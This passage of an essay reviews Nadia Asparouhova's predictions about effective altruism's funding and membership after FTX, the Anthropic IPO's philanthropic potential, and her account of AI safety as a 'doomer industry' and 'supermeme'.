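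Committed members weren't solely responsible for the recovery either. The Centre, which is well funded, did much of the work, though volunteers might have managed some of it alone. The Centre says that in 2025 it made its first concerted effort since FTX to grow the community, and its staff rose from 42 to 66 that year.

Asparouhova's warning about relying on one funder was right about the Future Fund's grantees but has so far been wrong about the movement as a whole. The movement survived largely because it had another funder, which is a decent argument for her wish that it had many.

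### Is it still a club?

In *Idea machines*, Asparouhova also expected effective altruism to always be a "club" community, one that retains its members well but gains few new ones, like a hobby group.

The Centre's counts give some idea of its size. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, reported these numbers of people:

| What they did | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least a first step, such as reading several pages of the main website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
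| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 |
| Read 20 or more Forum posts and wrote something there | 1,809 | 1,798 |
| Finished an online course | 561 | 769 |
| Attended a virtual event | 1,230 | 2,630 |
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 |

This was a good year for recruitment. The London conference drew 1,596 people, the most at any EA Global until then, as its organiser wrote in *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). One commenter asked for figures for more years, since a 25 percent rise means less if engagement often swings by 10 or 20 percent. The table starts after one of the two years of decline, so it doesn't show whether the movement is back to its 2022 size. Activity on the Forum, where much of the movement's debate takes place, hardly changed.

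A pledge to give away 10 percent of one's income is a better sign of commitment than a visit to a website. Giving What We Can gained about 600 new pledgers in 2023, 900 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025. It reached 10,000 pledgers in August 2025, sixteen years after it started, and its *August News* (2025) reported that pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024. The organisation eventually wants a million pledgers, which would take about 900 years at the 2025 rate. It is counting on much faster growth, and its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* set a target of roughly 1,500 new pledges for the year.

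So the forecast has held up on limited recruitment, but I'm less sure about the part on keeping members, where the evidence is mixed. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, 49 percent more than the year before. It attributed the growth mostly to returning donors, who gave 77 percent more. That looks like a club, although many of GiveWell's donors wouldn't call themselves effective altruists.

The pledge figures are less encouraging. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* estimates that the average new Giving What We Can pledger will donate roughly $100,000 over a lifetime. Someone earning $60,000 who kept the 10% pledge for forty years would give $240,000. Some pledgers earn less, but the gap suggests that many stop early. The evaluation treats retention as something to improve.

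A member count also doesn't show how much a few rich members matter. In 2024, all the pledgers together gave about a twentieth of what Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker directed in 2025.

### Looking for other donors

That grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly to show that it no longer worked for just one couple, and partly because journalists had confused it with OpenAI and applicants had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. It turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Coefficient Giving said on the EA Forum that its relationship with effective altruism had not changed and that it would keep funding groups such as the Centre.

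Coefficient had some success with other donors. It directed more than $100 million of their money in 2024, according to the announcement of its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and more than $200 million in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). But the total it directed also grew by over half, to more than $1 billion, so other donors' share rose only from perhaps 15 percent to about a fifth. Nearly all the rest came from Good Ventures. Coefficient had more donors than before, but the movement was also receiving more of Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

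Coefficient's lifetime total is less clear. Coefficient reported a total of more than $4 billion in November 2025. In 2026 Stanford PACS put Moskovitz and Tuna's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion, and in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that Coefficient had directed more than $8 billion. Even another record year would hardly explain the rise to $8 billion, but that figure may include money promised but not yet paid.

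GiveWell's experience shows that depending on one funder creates uncertainty even when the funder stays. When Coefficient announced a commitment in 2023, GiveWell didn't expect the support to continue past 2025. It did, partly because Good Ventures had more money and partly because Coefficient had re-evaluated how GiveWell's grants compared with its own. In July 2026 the commitment rose to $1 billion, as GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The increase was very good for GiveWell, but the money still depended on the wealth of the couple behind Good Ventures and on Coefficient's calculations.

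The Centre has also tried to broaden the donor base by merging with EA Funds, which pools smaller donations. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. That helps, but it is about 1 percent of what Coefficient directed.

### Anthropic's money

A much larger source of money appeared in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued that share at $112 billion. Many of the 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches their gifts of shares with its own. If the founders gave away 5 percent of that $112 billion each year, they would give $5.6 billion annually, more than five times what Coefficient directed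 in its record year.

Not all of this will go to effective altruist causes. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have distanced themselves from the movement, and at least one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. But the company still has close ties to the movement. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

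In some ways this money is safer than Bankman-Fried's. Anthropic has a real product and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, pointed out that even if the whole industry crashed, no court would claw back gifts employees had made from legitimately earned shares. And thousands of people will decide separately what to give, so one person being arrested or changing their mind couldn't stop all of it.

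But nearly all of them hold the same stock. In March 2026, Transformer estimated the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Its value roughly tripled in eight months and could also fall quickly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic too, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so a crash could hurt both the old funders and the new ones.

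For now, Anthropic's wealth mostly moves the risk Asparouhova described from one person to one company. The risk should fall as people sell their shares and give the money away or invest it in something else. Charities that budget for promised donations before that happens would repeat the Future Fund grantees' mistake.

If a thousand new donors all follow Coefficient's advice, the same small group will still pick the causes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he didn't expect his own to be "overwhelmingly dominant". Charities that scrutinise AI companies also have a problem because their donors would own shares in one of those companies.

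The donors may not follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, thinks the founders will give eventually, asking what else they would do with the money: "Leave your kid $14b?" Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, said that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to matter a lot.

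### Keeping the ideas and dropping the name

The organisations have mostly survived. The Future Fund is gone, and Effective Ventures had only the Centre left to spin out by early 2026, but the Centre is growing and GiveWell and Coefficient are larger than ever. The habit of comparing causes to find the best use of each dollar is also doing well, judging by how much money is given on that basis.

The effective altruism name has fared worse. One job candidate told the Centre that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put it on her CV. She changed her mind because of an April Fools' post, one of the most popular of its kind, that made fun of people who call themselves merely "adjacent" to the movement. The Centre wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because the damaged brand made some candidates nervous.

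Outsiders seem to mind less. In an early 2025 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, people who had heard of effective altruism mostly liked it, about as much as they had a year earlier. Some critics are hostile. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, described Anthropic's newly rich employees as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight", or at least "EA-curious". Shultz means this as a complaint, but it also fairly describes how someone can hold the ideas without using the label.

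In 2025, Asparouhova described effective altruism as a "carryover" from the early 2010s, a description that fits the movement's name better than its money. The ideas existed before the name, and people who already know each other, as many at Anthropic do, can fund each other's projects without it. But a student in a town with no local group needs a name to search for. If enough members keep the ideas and stop using the name, the movement will have more trouble recruiting such students and will become more like the club Asparouhova predicted.

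## AI safety as a "doomer industry"

Asparouhova's *Mapping out the tribes of climate* came out on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of it is about climate change, but a long addendum introduces what she calls a "doomer industry", the pool of talent that forms around a perceived threat to civilisation. People in a doomer industry feel that they should put the threat ahead of anything else they might want to work on. One of her main examples is AI safety, work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Others are biosecurity, misinformation and population decline.

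In *Understanding climate as tribes, not a social cause*, Asparouhova wanted to know why so many of her peers in tech were leaving their jobs to work on climate, when homelessness and global poverty didn't attract them in the same way. She had studied environmental science and worked for a year with endowments that invested in climate. For two months she read blog posts, interviews and tweets and listened to podcasts, taking more than 80,000 words of notes. She was more interested in how people described their goals and motives than in whether their claims were right. She then checked her impressions in a few conversations with people who worked in climate. For the addendum, she compared forums, blog posts and institutional writing from climate and AI safety.

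This is a sensible way to learn how people explain themselves, but they may not know or admit why they took a job, and it misses people who never write or go on podcasts. Asparouhova says her account is centred on America, and she got many of her career stories from one podcast, My Climate Journey. She writes far less about AI safety than about climate, and mentions no conversations with people who work in AI safety.

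### What the two fields share

Asparouhova found three common features, starting with a disaster that would affect everything but has no agreed details or date. She thinks such a disaster makes a career easy to justify, because nobody can blame you for trying to save the world. She was surprised by how little people agreed about what would happen. The novelist Jonathan Franzen wrote that people under thirty were all but guaranteed to see things like massive crop failures and imploding economies. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Our World in Data, couldn't find any credible scientist behind a protester's warning of famine in Europe within 20 years.

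Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on April Fools' Day 2022, not entirely as a joke, that humanity wasn't going to survive and should aim to die with more dignity. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Asparouhova also quotes a LessWrong user who thought extinction was possible but found other people's step-by-step predictions "bizarrely precise". That user was objecting to too much detail, so "vague" describes the field better than it describes the individual forecasts, which were specific but didn't agree with each other.

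The second feature is a related business. Most causes depend on a few donors and pay less than the market does, but people in a doomer industry can earn a good salary, or join after getting rich in the related business. Rachel Delacour sold a business software startup and wanted to help with climate, but felt she couldn't go back to university to become a chemist, so she co-founded a carbon accounting company. Asparouhova told Patel in an interview that there's no money in global poverty, which is why people don't all go to work on it.

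In AI safety the cause and the business are closer than "nearby" suggests. As Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*, Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel invested within weeks. Sam Altman and Elon Musk later founded OpenAI so that one of those two, Demis Hassabis, couldn't create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most tasks). In 2021 seven senior OpenAI staff, who reportedly didn't trust its leaders on safety, left to found Anthropic. So people who were worried about AI helped to start the industry they worry about, and it now employs many of them. (Justen works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.)

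A doomer industry may not need a business, however. Asparouhova names one for climate, AI safety, misinformation and population decline, but not for biosecurity or global catastrophic risk, which are also on her list of doomer industries.

Asparouhova's third feature is a setting that produces many new ideas. Climate draws on agriculture, materials science and other fields, while AI safety had LessWrong and the research labs at Google and OpenAI. Journalists like these subjects because nobody can verify the predicted disaster and someone might get extremely rich, and their coverage attracts more talent and money. This feature partly follows from the other two, so her list describes something closer to one process than to three separate tests.

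Asparouhova is less sure why doomer industries exist now. She considers a theory from Michael Shellenberger, an environmentalist who campaigns for nuclear power, that people needed a new apocalypse once the Cold War ended. Climate change became a widespread concern much later, though. The share of Americans whom Yale researchers class as "alarmed" about it rose from 18 percent in 2017 to 33 percent in 2021. Asparouhova told Patel that such work had been attracting talented people for perhaps five years, and that she wasn't very confident about the explanation.

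AI safety is older than that. Yudkowsky was writing about how to design a benevolent AI in 2001. Three years earlier, he had wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible and had called reaching it the "Interim Meaning of Life". The phrase supports Asparouhova's view that people go looking for a mission. But his mission began with hope, and he became afraid later, when he worked on the problem and couldn't find a solution that satisfied him.

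### Hope on the inside

Asparouhova found very little talk of doom among people working on climate, though she had first assumed that the work appealed to "doomer types". The specialists mostly liked the problem they worked on, and those who had switched from other careers wanted more meaningful work. The gloom came largely from the media, a small tribe of activists and people outside the field.

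She found a parallel in a story from Anders Sandberg, who researches global catastrophic risks. When a friend asked him about the imminent collapse of society, Sandberg was confused about why anyone expected one. He noticed that the two people in the conversation who worked on such risks were "pretty optimistic", while the others were gloomy.

Asparouhova explains the insiders' optimism by saying that people without hope wouldn't take the job. That is plausible, but it means their optimism may come from who applies rather than from what they know. For AI safety, her only evidence that insiders are optimistic is Sandberg's story, and Yudkowsky, the field's best-known figure, is a counterexample.

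Later evidence suggests that people can be hopeful and frightened at the same time. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks an AI takeover is 40 percent likely. Yet Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes him telling an interviewer that the problem had once seemed to need some brilliant new insight, but now looked more like a list of 40 things to do, "none of which seem that hard". He is optimistic that the work can succeed, but much less optimistic that anyone will do it.

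### Competing with climate

Asparouhova thinks causes built around different apocalypses mostly don't compete, because they attract different crowds, who live in "parallel doomer universes". She makes an exception for effective altruism, writing in a footnote that it's "probably no accident" that effective altruists consistently undervalue climate, given how much they already devote to AI safety.

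Effective altruists would answer that climate is less neglected. If thousands of capable people and billions of dollars already go to a problem, the best opportunities have probably been taken, and one more person or dollar will do less there than on a problem few people work on. Asparouhova's own essay supplies good evidence for this. She writes that climate technology received 14 cents of every venture capital dollar in 2021, and that the field had no shortage of talent or funding. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety within effective altruism, gave the cause a little over $530 million in almost ten years.

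The timing also counts against Asparouhova, because it suggests that Tuna and Karnofsky didn't invent the test to protect AI safety's budget. They were already asking how many people worked on each problem by 2014, but AI became an official focus for Open Philanthropy only in 2016. Karnofsky had also published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012.

Effective altruists could still apply it with a bias, and perhaps she suspects they do. "Undervalues" also implies that climate deserves a higher rank, but she never argues that it does. A fairer check is how effective altruists rank AI safety as it attracts more money and people. The argument that it is neglected will weaken, and those who keep it at the top will have to rely more on the size of the danger.

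### Thirty years or ten

Asparouhova noticed that predicted climate and AI disasters, which should have nothing to do with each other, both seemed to be about thirty years away. She thought this was the ideal distance. A disaster due in ten years would raise doubts and force people to act immediately, while one due in fifty would feel too remote. Thirty years is hard to predict but falls within the lives of most working adults. She didn't think anyone was making up the date on purpose, but she thought it revealed something about "our underlying collective psychology".

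Asparouhova doesn't tally any forecasts to support the figure. For climate, there is also a more mundane explanation, since many governments had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, 28 years after she wrote.

The predicted date of the AI disaster has come closer over time. By December 2025, according to Justen, both of the main AI safety camps thought that powerful AI would probably arrive within a decade and end badly, and one group of forecasters had called its scenario *AI 2027*. If psychology kept the disaster thirty years off, the date should have receded, and people in 2025 should have been worrying about 2055.

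On Asparouhova's theory, a date that close should have made the subject less gripping, but AI safety grew. In 2022 she associated it mostly with one institute. By 2025 people worked on it at the big AI companies, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and at a US government centre for AI standards. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, had joined the cause. The $530 million is a running total since 2016, so it doesn't show how fast grants rose after her essay. In September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, up from 37 percent in 2021, although their concern could as easily be about jobs as about extinction.

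She was right about how people would react to a near date. Some demanded immediate action. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that this didn't go far enough. Others, including many academics and a new movement that wanted faster AI development, doubted the whole story. But both reactions made AI safety more prominent. Her theory also leaves out the most likely reason the date moved, which is that ChatGPT and its successors gave people something to base a forecast on.

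### Beyond MIRI

When Patel asked which tribes would form around AI, Asparouhova said it was too early to know. She said people still tended to reduce AI safety to MIRI or something equally specific, and she likened MIRI's outlook to that of climate doomers. She expected other philosophies to form as more people used AI.

Her climate essay, which describes seven tribes with quite different goals, gives an idea of what she had in mind. Energy maximalists want nearly limitless power, eco-globalists want targets and regulation, and neopastoralists want to be self-reliant when society breaks down. The tribes now mostly oppose each other, and no longer people who deny that the climate is changing.

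Justen's guide, written three years later, makes it possible to compare:

| Camp | What it thinks | When it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and LessWrong | AI will probably kill everyone unless we stop building it | 2000s |
| Open Philanthropy's network | The danger is grave, but a cautious company might help to avert it | Around 2016 |
| Ethics and bias | AI does harm now, through biased decisions and exploited workers | Mid-2010s |
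| Accelerationists, later the "Tech Right" | Catastrophe is a fantasy, and regulation is the real threat | Late 2022 |
| Donald Trump's populist base | AI companies threaten jobs, children and religious values | By 2025 |

Her forecast was right in that new camps formed quickly. It was also fairly safe, because three of the five camps already existed when she made it. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI safety was mostly MIRI was overlooking Open Philanthropy, which had been making grants in the field for six years.

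The first two camps do behave like her climate tribes. They agree there's a problem but attack each other over the solution, especially over Anthropic. Some people around Yudkowsky consider the company hypocritical for building what it warns about, while many in Open Philanthropy's network hope it will set a safer standard for its rivals.

The other camps fit less well, because they don't agree that there is a catastrophe to prevent. In Asparouhova's history, climate advocates divided into tribes only after they had persuaded the public that the problem was real. AI already has tribes, but people still disagree about whether the danger is real. The tribes can still cooperate. In July 2025 the populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both opposed a measure to punish states for regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

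### Supermemes

Asparouhova returned to these ideas in her 2025 book *Antimemetics*, which is mainly about important ideas that don't spread, such as taboos. In Metalabel's *Exploring "Antimemetics" with author Nadia Asparouhova*, she said she had been thinking about it for three years, so she must have started around the time of the climate essay. The book also covers the opposite kind of idea, "supermemes", which spread fast and seem enormously important. In a passage quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025), she calls them "intellectual sinkholes" that leave a network little attention for anything else.

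AI risk is one of Asparouhova's examples of a supermeme. Shivar's review, *Antimemetics by Nadia Asparouhova*, lists it with wars and climate change, and she gave the same example in Lux Capital's *Nadia Asparouhova on ANTIMEMETICS*. Her description of supermemes there is close to that of a doomer industry. They appeal to deeply held values, have no definite date and seem to affect the whole world, so people keep thinking about them in case ignoring them is a mistake.

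The LessWrong post *anti memes x risk edition* describes nearly the opposite problem. It cites Rob Miles, who argued in 2022 that even people in AI safety don't take seriously the idea that humanity might not survive, and admitted two years later that he still hadn't fully absorbed it. He and Asparouhova could both be right, since people can talk about a danger constantly and still plan as if it didn't exist.

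### Whether the danger is real

Explaining why people are drawn to a cause doesn't show whether they are right about it. Asparouhova compares doomer industries to the world wars and the Cold War, which were real threats that also gave talented people a shared purpose.

For the most part Asparouhova doesn't claim otherwise. In the climate essay she calls the threats "perceived" and takes no position on how likely an AI catastrophe is. She told Patel that AI was still "a big mystery box" to her. She also doesn't believe that contagious ideas explain everything. In August 2025 she wrote in her newsletter, *Monomythical*, that memes and mimicry might explain some of our behaviour, but that she was dissatisfied with people who stopped there.

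Her vocabulary is less neutral, and includes "mind-virus" and comparisons to religion. In the Lux Capital interview, she also gave advice as well as explanation. She said that part of her sees the common shape of these ideas and chooses to be "immune" to them, and she suggested that people might try to forget supermemes a little. She had only "medium confidence" in this, and acknowledged that some supermemes contain some truth.

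Advising people to become immune to supermemes is risky. In 2019, a warning about a pandemic had every feature of a supermeme, including the lack of a predicted date, and anyone immune to such ideas would have ignored it. Asparouhova listed biosecurity as a doomer industry in 2022, less than three years after Covid-19 appeared.

Judging AI risk requires looking at the technology and at what companies and governments do with it. People who have done so still disagree widely. Jonas Vollmer, whom Dahlgren counts among the moderates, puts the chance that AI kills us and runs the world itself at 20 percent. The physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of AI at over 90 percent if companies can keep releasing superintelligent systems without an approval process like the one for drugs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would transform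 society as electricity did, and that we shouldn't treat it as an impending superintelligence.

Studying motives won't settle this, because every side has them. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes AI researchers' bold claims to vague theory, their worldviews and opportunism. An investor who says that AI is perfectly safe could have the same failings. Asparouhova is relaxed about the technology. In Every's *What Jhana Meditation Can Teach Us About LLMs*, she said that she used ChatGPT every day and enjoyed that nobody fully understands how it works. Many safety researchers consider that lack of understanding a reason to worry.

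She has a better test than immunity, which is what the people working on a supermeme accomplish. She admires Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, because it turned a crisis into a specific goal with a clear end. AI safety has no single goal like that, though Shlegeris's list of 40 things comes closer than a general fear of doom. It does have some results. Paul Christiano, a prolific LessWrong poster, was one of the main developers of a method for training AI models on human judgements of their answers. The method made chatbots more helpful and better behaved, but also easier to sell, and people in the field still argue about whether it reduced the danger or brought it closer.
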